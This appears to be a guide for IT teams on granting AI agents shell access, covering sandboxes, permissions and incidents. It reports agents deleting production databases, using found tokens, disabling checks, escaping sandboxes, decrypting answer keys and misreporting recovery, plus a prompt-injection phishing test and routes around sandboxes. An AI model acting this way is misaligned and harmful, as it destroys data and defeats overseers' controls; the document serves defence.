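# Giving AI agents shell access in a company: sandboxing, permissions, cost and oversight

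## What shell access gives an agent, and why companies grant it

A shell is a text interface for starting programs on a computer and combining them, and bash is the most common one. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. If it is allowed to run shell commands, the agent can do most of what a person could do by typing at the same machine, such as searching files, installing software, querying a database or changing the settings of a cloud server.

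Programmers took up such agents early, in products like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the design has since spread to other office work. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, among the products now built on a command-line agent. Shell access is hard for an IT or security team to approve because nobody knows beforehand which commands the agent will run, but it is worth having for the same reason.

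### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. It depends on the harness to open a file or start a program. The harness is the software around the model that carries out its requests and enforces the product's rules. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts the tools, the memory, the permission boundaries and the agent loop as parts of the harness.

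Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, and a harmless job is enough to follow it. Suppose somebody at an online shop wants to know which errors turned up in last week's log files, the files in which the shop's software records what it does, one line per event. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer. One of Codex's tools runs shell commands, and its definition has a single required field, the command. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something:

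```
ls /var/log/shop
```

The harness runs the command, which lists the files in a folder. It adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Say the list has one file per day, and the older files are compressed. With those names in its input, the model writes a second command that can read both sorts:

```
zgrep -h ' ERROR ' /var/log/shop/app-2026-11-2[3-9].log* |
  cut -d' ' -f3- | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head -5
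```

This command picks out the lines marked as errors from 23 to 29 November, strips the time and label from each, counts identical messages and prints the five most common. Each vertical bar passes one program's output to the next. The model gets five short lines back. It then either requests another command or writes its answer to the user, which ends the turn. Bolin warns that a single turn can run to hundreds of tool calls.

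The model writes commands but does not run them. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes a setup in which Claude returns the text of a command and the developer's application runs it. The application manages the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks. It also keeps one bash session open between calls, so a change of folder or a stored setting carries over to the next command. The harness or the operating system must therefore enforce any firm restriction. Instructions to the model influence which commands it writes, but they cannot stop a command once the harness has accepted it.

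A team should also check which tools a restriction covers. Codex can run its shell tool in a sandbox, where software outside the model limits access to files and the network. According to Bolin, that sandbox does not cover tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. Those tools must provide their own guardrails.

### The command runs as the user

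The kernel is the program at the centre of an operating system. It manages memory, disks and network connections and controls access to them. A process is a running program, and every process belongs to a user account. To open a file or contact another computer, a process has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. The kernel checks what the account is allowed to do, then allows or refuses the call.

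A process normally runs under the account of the process that started it. The employee starts the harness, the harness starts bash, and bash starts the search program, so all three run under the employee's account. File permissions on Unix-like systems depend on the account, so a command from the agent has the same file access as one the employee types. As Gyorffy notes in *Your coding agent has your keys*, the operating system treats a local coding agent as one more process under the user's account.

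An agent with shell access inherits a lot from the user who runs it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that an agent on a developer's machine works alongside source code and SSH keys, the files that log their owner in to other computers. Many people also keep passwords and access keys in environment variables, the named settings that a shell passes to the programs it starts. GitLab's agents get every variable in the user's session except three of GitLab's own tokens, according to its *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*.

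Logged-in tools are easier to overlook. If an employee signed in to a cloud provider's command-line tool this morning, the tool has probably stored a credential that the agent can use without knowing the password. The agent can also reach any internal system that the employee's workstation can reach, because its network requests come from that workstation. Snowflake, a data company, tells users that its desktop agent can, with their approval, run shell commands on their machine and database queries on their Snowflake account, which it calls "an inherent property of the product".

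Permission prompts do not reduce these rights. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the file tools ask permission before working outside the folder where the agent started, but Anthropic warns that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the account can. Claude Code also saves a copy of a file before editing it, which the user can restore, but Anthropic offers no such way to undo actions on remote databases or deployments.

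A company can give a command fewer rights than its user has by running the command in a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated group of processes with its own view of files and network, though it usually shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. It ran in a virtual machine that could access only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder on the host, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

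### The same job with a narrow tool

The shop could also have solved its log problem without a shell. A programmer writes a function that reads error messages from log files and counts them, and the harness offers the model only that. The model's request then looks like this:

```
find_log_errors(service="shop", start="2026-11-23", end="2026-11-29")
```

The answer is the same five lines, but here the model only fills in three blanks, and the programmer has already decided what happens next. The harness can check that the service exists and that the dates make sense, and store each request in a form that an auditor can search. If the programmer wrote the code correctly, nothing the model writes in those blanks will delete a file.

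Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the harness receives every shell command as a string of text, whether the command counts errors or wipes a disk, while a call to a dedicated tool has named arguments that the harness can inspect, block or log. Anthropic suggests using dedicated tools especially for actions that are hard to reverse, and asking the user to confirm them.

Next, the employee asks whether the payment errors began after Thursday's release. With a shell, the agent can look up the release in the version history and compare the times. With only the narrow tool, it can't answer until somebody writes more code, because that tool returns counts without times and no other tool reads the version history. Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, gives a more demanding example, in which compressed production logs are too large for the model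 to read. The agent writes a script that loads them into a temporary database, matches requests to errors and prints five records with failure counts and response times. A narrow tool could do this only if its author had thought of that analysis in advance.

Filtering out dangerous commands is an unreliable way to secure a shell. The sample filter in Anthropic's documentation allows nine simple programs and rejects the symbols that join commands, so it would block the harmless log search above. It also misses some joined commands, and the documentation calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) observes more generally that specific tasks are very hard to block once an application can execute arbitrary commands, since an agent can write a script that does a blocked task another way.

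OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where they can. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an application that has to write its output to a file. A shell could do this, but it would also let the application run any other command, so OWASP recommends a function that only writes files. The advice makes sense for such a small job, because the whole task is known in advance and the shell's extra freedom has no use.

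### Why companies grant the shell anyway

Most jobs are less predictable than writing a file, and models are good at bash. Their training included a lot of public code, including scripts and build instructions. In late 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with only a bash tool and a text editor, which Anthropic said was the best result at the time. Schmid calls current models "superhuman" in bash, meaning only that they write throwaway command-line programs faster than most developers could. He also reports, without giving figures, that a shell-centred agent matched or beat one with separate file tools on the same coding tasks.

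*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In the study, researchers at the software company ServiceNow gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms. Some agents had a terminal and could write their own requests to each platform's programming interface (API), while others had off-the-shelf catalogues of tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent completed 72.7% of the tasks and the tool agent completed 32.9%. The gap was similar with three other models.

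One task was to order an iPad. The tool agent found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent made several faulty requests, corrected them and placed the order. Having more tools did not solve this problem. The tool agent did worst on the platform with 83 narrow tools (11.5%) and best on the one with seven general tools (55.6%).

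When Bechard and colleagues gave the tool agent one general tool that could send any request to the API, most of the gap closed. This weakens the case for the shell, because the gain came mainly from letting the model compose its own requests, and a company can allow that on one platform without giving the agent access to a whole computer. The researchers also used the existing tool catalogues unchanged, and a more complete one might have done better.

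Mak and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, compared the designs on a wider range of work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a simulated software company, agents with only bash scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with a catalogue of 60 purpose-built tools. The lead shrank to between 4.8 and 7.4 points on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the choice made little difference in corporate law. Adding the catalogue to bash did not detectably raise scores. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, describes how the company had reached a similar design by trial, replacing most of a data agent's special tools with bash and keeping one for running database queries.

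The shell also let the agents do things the researchers did not want. While Mak and colleagues were preparing the simulated company, some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public scoring scripts. Others read the files behind their simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers had to block the scripts and encrypt the files to get meaningful results. In a real company, the same access can allow overeager actions, which are steps that help with the task but that the user never authorised. It can also expose the company to prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions.

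Companies grant agents shell access because they expect the work to be worth the risk. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It said such access had since become routine and had made its developers more productive, but it was judging its own product and gave no measurements. Anthropic also acknowledged that granting more access increases the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

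Mak and colleagues recommend bash where a company can isolate the commands, and a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules demand one. The single API tool and the shell with separate, guarded tools for actions that are hard to undo fall between the two. Filling in three blanks in a form is enough to get the shop's weekly error count, but an engineer who has to find out why the errors began cannot list the commands beforehand. The team therefore has to decide how much of the shell's freedom each job needs before it chooses any product or setting.

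## Working out what could go wrong

The agent that counts last week's errors at the online shop only needs to read files, but it has all the permissions of its user's account. It could delete the logs, change the shop's database or send customer records to a stranger. Before limiting that access, the team needs to know what might lead an agent to do such things and how bad the result could be.

### Five causes of harm

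Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes three ways the model's own behavior can go wrong, which makes five causes in total. They are worth keeping separate because a control that stops one may have no effect on another.

A careless employee might tell the agent to skip a check that slows the work, or to run a destructive command they don't understand. A malicious employee might tell it to copy the customer list. In both cases the agent is following instructions, so the company depends mostly on the limits it already places on that employee.

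An honest mistake starts with a wrong assumption about what something is or who depends on it. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Folders can cause similar confusion. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that deletes everything under such a link may also delete the original files.

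An overeager agent might use a password it came across during its task, or delete something in its way. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for security managers, describes an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent pays to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company permits payments of that size to that vendor, but it never authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

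A mistake and an overeager action are sometimes hard to tell apart. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It should have asked instead of guessing, because the job could have belonged to somebody else.

With prompt injection, the agent works for an outside attacker but still has the user's rights.

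The remaining cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, found no "dangerous coherent goals" and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is a developer's judgement of its own product. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before letting its staff use it as an agent, but those tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which the company found only later by monitoring the model's everyday use.

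An IT team can limit what an agent can access, even though it can hardly determine what goals the model has. These limits apply whatever the cause of a harmful command.

### What Anthropic's incident log contains

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents and has published short descriptions of some entries. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote git repository, which is the shared copy of a team's code and its version history. Each branch holds a separate line of work. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a database that was in live use.

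Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. That fits the token and the migration well, since in both cases the agent took an unapproved step towards finishing its task. The deleted branches also involve a misunderstanding. In a version that Anthropic adapted for publication, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches and deleted those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic objects that the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible, so the agent had no clear authority for it.

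Other examples adapted from the log follow the same pattern. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Another tried a release again with a check switched off because the check was blocking it. None of these cases needed an attacker, and the agents mostly used access they already had. Anthropic doesn't say how many entries the log contains, so the log can help a company recognise kinds of failure but not estimate how often they happen.

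### Why better models can still do more damage

A team can think of risk as the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, but that the potential damage has kept growing.

There is good evidence that newer models are less likely to take destructive actions, though most of it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions in production systems 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of the time and Mythos Preview 0.8%. On a separate set of more than 100 coding tasks, Mythos Preview also scored higher than Opus 4.6 at avoiding destructive commands and at checking its assumptions before acting.

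The errors that disappear as models become more capable are mainly the obvious ones, such as misreading a situation. A more capable model also has more ways to get past an obstacle, including ways nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. One model recognised which benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answer key.

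Mythos Preview had the same tendency. Anthropic's staff complained most often that the final version kept trying when it hit an obstacle and should have waited for a person. Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). More of these attempts came from earlier versions than from the final one, and they were most common when the agent lacked the access it needed for its task or when a fault blocked its work. During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the connection only to finish its task.

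These rates are small, but agents produce many completions. If a company's agents produced a million a month and got around restrictions in 0.01% of them, the company would have 100 cases a month to deal with. The company's actual rate could be lower or higher, because Anthropic measured this one on its own internal work.

Companies also give better models harder jobs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering, in which a careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because clients follow the experienced guide on harder climbs.

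A more reliable agent can create a larger expected loss if the company gives it more access. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has an 8% chance of deleting a database during a risky job, and it can reach only a test database that would cost $500 to rebuild. The expected loss is $40. A newer model has a 0.8% chance, so the company lets it work on the production database, whose loss would cost $100,000. The expected loss is now $800, which is twenty times larger, even though the newer model is a tenth as likely to delete a database.

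A new model does not always improve on the last. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. In June 2026 it judged the newer Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall behaviour, but found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goal. Analyses of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware of breaking a rule while it did so. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic tested for the specific behaviour it had seen, including recklessness and probing of boundaries, and Mythos 5 did unusually badly. A team should therefore repeat its assessment when the vendor replaces the model.

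### The phishing exercise

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher ran a controlled attack on the company's own staff by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee ran the prompt. Most of it read like routine setup instructions, but it also told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

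The phishing attack succeeded in 24 out of 25 repeats, so Claude offered almost no protection against this prompt once an employee had pasted it in. All the repeats used the same prompt, so this is not a general success rate for phishing.

A check on user intent compares the agent's next action with the user's request. In the exercise, the attacker's instruction to send out the credentials arrived as the user's request, so the action matched it. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. If the instruction had come from a web page, the action would not have matched the user's request, and a classifier could have detected the difference.

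The company concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked here. A network rule could have blocked the upload whatever the reason, and a limit on file access could have prevented the agent from reading the credentials.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might pick up the prompt, so the staff added a marker string to the conversation to help them notice if one did. A team that treats its internal chat as a trusted source should account for the text people paste into it.

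### Losses in production

Three incidents outside Anthropic's log are well enough documented to examine what was lost and which access made the loss possible.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and had put the project under a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes to production systems. The freeze did not stop the agent, because the agent could reach the production database while it was working on development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases and improved its system for restoring earlier versions.

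The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin then recovered it by hand, and said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's answer. The agent's apology, in which it said it had panicked, received a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence about why the agent deleted the data, since the agent had just been wrong about the recovery.

The second loss happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database and its attached backups in nine seconds with a single request. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

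Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab explains that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and that nobody had told it to delete a database. It found a Railway access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

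Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the API the agent used carried it out immediately. The same request also made the backups look unavailable. Railway still recovered all the data, and it has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Of the five causes, overeagerness fits best. Abdelwahab adds that agents often misunderstand the difference between production and test systems, so a mistake may also have played a part.

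The cause of the third incident is disputed. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service failed after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* relays the Financial Times's report that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon says the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

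The two accounts largely agree about what access Kiro had, though they disagree about blame. According to The Verge, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected because of human error. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A dispute about AI's part in later outages continued into 2026. Fortune (2026) cites press reports that an internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents" before someone removed the reference. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

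The Replit and Railway customers both got their data back, but this was partly luck, since neither knew at first that recovery was possible. Others may not recover theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that erased months of work and left the show unable to air. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI, and its count can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many agents were in use.

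### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Theft needs different conditions from accidental deletion. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three that are dangerous together:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning any text that an attacker could have written or altered.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away.

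Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says the problem arises because a language model receives the user's request, the harness's instructions and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents for general personal use and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. The paper did not test coding agents, but the Codex loop also adds each command's output to the conversation.

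*Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a company whose ticket system automatically takes in support requests from the public. An attacker files a request that contains hidden instructions to look for login tokens. When an employee gives an agent the routine task of going through the tickets, the agent may follow those instructions and post any tokens it finds as a comment. The attacker can read the tokens if comments are public.

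Counting the shop's errors can also meet all three conditions. The agent has the employee's files, stored keys and network access. The log may be untrusted, because error messages often include text that a visitor typed into a search box or a form, and the agent may have to read that text to produce the five lines of statistics the employee wants.

Removing any one of the three conditions blocks this route. A team could mask visitors' text before the agent sees the logs, or run the job where there are no keys and no network connection. Preventing data from leaving takes care, because even an image request can carry data in its URL, and files have left Claude Cowork through a destination Anthropic had approved. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends splitting larger jobs between sessions. One session reads the company's code and writes a list of questions, another searches the web for answers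 without access to the code, and a person reads the results before they go back to the first session.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a broader rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise it. Including the ability to change things matters for shell access, because an attacker could get an agent to delete a database without sending any data out.

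Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS deletion illustrates this, since no published account of it mentions text from an attacker. An agent that reads only the company's own files could satisfy the rule and still delete the database, so the team has to assess theft and accidents separately.

### Listing the damage for each job

OpenAI suggests identifying the most consequential thing an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision, which it calls the maximum completed effect. For an agent that drafts replies to customers, a person's approval may prevent a bad reply from going out, but it comes too late to stop the agent from reading sensitive records.

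The same question helps to fill in a table for each job. The entries below are for the shop and assume that the agent runs under an engineer's account with access to production. Another team would keep the causes and replace the rest. It should write "yes" in the last column only after restoring the resource in a trial, because in an emergency the agent and the screen may both be wrong about whether recovery is possible. Lemkin's agent was wrong about this, and PocketOS's backups looked lost when they were not.

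| Cause | Resource at risk | Can the damage be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or malicious user | Customer records that the engineer can open | No, once a copy has left the company |
| Honest mistake about a resource | Production database that the agent takes for a test copy | Yes, up to the last backup, if the agent's account cannot delete the backups |
| Overeager action | Shared code branches; access tokens stored on the engineer's computer | Branches: usually, if a colleague has a copy. Tokens: the team can cancel them, but must also repair whatever the agent did with them |
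| Prompt injection | Keys, source code and customer data within the agent's reach | Keys: the team can replace them. Disclosed code and data: no |
| Model pursuing a goal of its own | Everything the account can reach, including the records of what the agent did | Only where backups and logs are out of the agent's reach |

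## Choosing where the commands run

Most rows of that table depend on what the engineer's account can reach. The team can limit what the agent's commands can reach, without changing the account or the model, by running them in a more confined environment. The options range from running commands on the engineer's laptop like any other program to running them on a rented machine that is deleted when the job ends. Tighter confinement limits the damage but also breaks more ordinary work, because developer tools need the user's files, logins and databases to be in their usual places.

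### Six places to run a command

The table below lists the options from weakest to strongest separation. It draws on Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, which compares options for Claude Code, and on Wang and Zheng's comparison of isolation tools. An image is the packaged set of files from which a container starts.

| Where the command runs | What enforces the limit | What the command can still reach | Start-up | Work that tends to break |
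|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the user's machine | The account's ordinary permissions | Everything the user can reach | Nothing extra | None |
| Operating-system sandbox on that machine | Extra rules in the machine's own kernel | Usually most files for reading, the project for writing, and approved network addresses | Milliseconds | Docker, many database clients, programs that rely on other programs on the machine |
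| Container | The host's kernel, which gives the process its own view of files and network | The folders, keys and network access that the team provides | A fraction of a second, once somebody has built the image | Mac programs, and anything missing from the image |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel layer between the container and the host | The same as in a container | Similar to a container | The same, plus some build tools |
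| Virtual machine (VM) | A hypervisor | The folders, keys and network access that the team provides | From a fraction of a second to a full boot | Work that needs programs on the host |
| Remote machine, deleted after the job | The provider's VM or container system | The code, keys and network access that the team sends along | Longest when it has to install everything afresh | Work with local files or databases, and anything that must outlast the session |

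An ordinary container sends its system calls straight to the host's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel could let a command escape the container. gVisor, which Google develops, sits between the two and acts as the container's kernel. Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, the company's chat product. That code runs on Anthropic's servers, and its files last for one session. Very little can go wrong on the user's computer, but the agent also can't do much there because it has no access to the user's files.

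A virtual machine (VM) can start quickly. Wang and Zheng list Firecracker, a system for very small VMs, as quicker to start than a Docker container, the most common kind of container. The company Docker offers a free product, Docker Sandboxes, that runs a coding agent in a small VM. The VM has its own Docker service, so the agent can build containers without touching the host's. According to Docker, the user's personal agent settings stay outside the VM, the host manages the login credentials, and Cursor runs in the VM without approval prompts by default.

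The table is ordered by how hard it is for a command to get out. What the team puts inside the environment matters just as much. A VM doesn't protect a customer database if somebody copies the database into it and leaves the network open. Anthropic warns that any set-up with network access can leak what the agent can read, and that the agent can still damage a project folder it can write to. Isolation also doesn't change what the model's provider receives, because the harness sends the provider the files the agent reads.

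### How the kernel confines a command

The kernel checks each system call against the account's permissions. A sandbox adds rules for one process, and that process's calls have to pass both checks.

Every process that the confined process starts inherits those rules. Suppose the agent runs the shop's tests, the test runner starts a script, and the script tries to delete a folder outside the project. The kernel blocks the deletion because the script has the same limits as the test command. A filter that checks the text of commands would have found only a harmless command to run the tests. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit the limits in Codex.

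Programs already running when the sandbox starts do not inherit its limits, which is why Docker causes trouble. The docker command sends a request to a background service with wide powers, which starts the container. That service runs outside the sandbox, so a command that can contact it can get around the limits. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket, the connection point for this service, effectively gives access to the host. Docker commands fail in Claude Code's sandbox unless the user exempts them.

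On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, which comes with the operating system. The harness writes a list of rules, called a profile, about files, network connections and other operations, then starts the command through `sandbox-exec`. The kernel applies the profile to the command and its descendant processes. Cursor generates its profile from the project's and the administrator's settings each time, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland. One of the rules prevents writes to git hooks, the scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments. Seatbelt has been deprecated since 2016, but Chrome still depends on it.

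Linux has several mechanisms, and each product combines them differently. A namespace gives a process its own view of some resource, such as the file system or the network. Claude Code and Codex create namespaces with a small program called bubblewrap, which needs no administrator rights. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command starts like this:

1. Bubblewrap builds a view of the disk in which the command can write to the project and a temporary folder, but only read most of the rest.
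2. It gives the command an empty network view, with no route to the real network. A relay carries permitted traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox.
3. An optional filter, if somebody has installed it, blocks connections to other programs on the machine.
4. The command starts inside these limits, and so does everything it launches.

The optional filter uses seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that allows or refuses system calls by type. Seccomp is poorly suited to protecting particular files because a filter cannot easily identify the file a call refers to. Landlock, another kernel feature, can restrict access to files. A process gives the kernel a list of the folders it may use, and cannot extend the list afterwards. Cursor uses Landlock for files and seccomp for unsafe calls, with bubblewrap as a fallback. Codex normally uses bubblewrap and seccomp, and falls back on Landlock where bubblewrap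 does not work.

An IT team should check that the sandbox starts on its Linux machines. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts the namespaces that bubblewrap needs, so the team may have to install an extra security profile. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Zed's *Sandboxing* documentation says that the code editor's agent may do the same and show a warning in the command's output.

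### Windows

Windows has no ready-made equivalent. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows, and Anthropic directs users who want a sandbox to WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows, where bubblewrap works as it does on any Linux machine. Cursor also runs its Linux sandbox in WSL2. Zed warns that when the project is on the Windows drive, WSL2 does not guarantee that a path the user approved will keep pointing to the same file. Zed could not exploit this in its tests, and the problem does not affect projects in WSL2's Linux file system.

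OpenAI built its own sandbox for native Windows. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why three existing tools did not fit. AppContainer suits applications that know in advance what they will need, but an agent does not know this. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable VM with an empty desktop, while Codex has to work with the user's real files and tools. It is also unavailable on the Home edition of Windows. Integrity labels, which rank how far Windows trusts a process, would have required OpenAI to make the project folder writable for every low-trust process on the computer.

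The first prototype could limit file writes but only discourage network use. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and any program could ignore them. The Windows firewall would have been reliable, but it could not single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's own account. OpenAI therefore gave the commands a separate account:

1. During set-up, which needs administrator rights, Codex creates two local accounts and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them.
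2. To run a command without network access, Codex starts a small helper program under the blocked account.
3. The helper creates a restricted token, a record of identity and privileges that Windows attaches to a process. With this token, a write succeeds only if the account has permission and a special sandbox identity has it too. OpenAI gives that identity write access to the project and any other folders the user has configured.
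4. The helper starts the command with the token, and the command's children inherit it.

The version that doesn't need administrator rights remains available as a fallback, but OpenAI's *Permissions* describes its network isolation as weaker. A company whose employees are not administrators of their laptops should therefore set up the other version for them.

### The designs and defaults of four products

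Claude Code launched without a sandbox. The agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could judge a command. Within weeks, users were approving prompts without paying much attention, so the company added a sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in late 2026. Once a user or administrator turns it on, commands inside it normally run without prompts. They can write to the project and a temporary folder, and can read almost the whole computer, including stored login keys unless the team blocks those files. The list of permitted network addresses starts empty, and Claude Code asks when a command first needs one. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after asking. An administrator can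 forbid these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that commands can usually write to the project but can't access the network, and that Codex asks the user when it needs more access. Codex also keeps the project's git records read-only. For a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to reverse, OpenAI recommends read-only access. Wiesen presents the default as a compromise between two worse options that Windows users had before the sandbox existed, which were to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

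Cursor has recommended a mode called Auto-review since May 2026 (Codex has a separate feature with the same name). According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Sandboxed commands can contact a long list of addresses by default, including package registries, GitHub and all of Google's API domains. They can also read files outside the project, but since October 2026 users have been able to limit reading to the project and an allowlist.

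Cursor's developers considered other designs on the Mac. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run. Containers could run only Linux programs, and VMs took too long to start and used too much memory. At first the agent kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked, so the developers changed the output to name the restriction that had stopped the command. The agent then recovered much better.

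Claude Cowork is for office workers, few of whom can read bash, so Anthropic put it in a VM. In the first version the whole agent loop ran inside the VM, and no program outside could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A tired user or a persuasive injected instruction can get that process to let a command run outside the sandbox.

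Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out of the VM because any failure during VM startup left the product unresponsive. Claude can now still answer and help find the fault. The code Claude runs stays inside the VM, which still limits its access to files and the network, so Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal. That judgment is reasonable for the commands, but a flaw in the loop itself could now do more harm because the loop runs on the user's computer.

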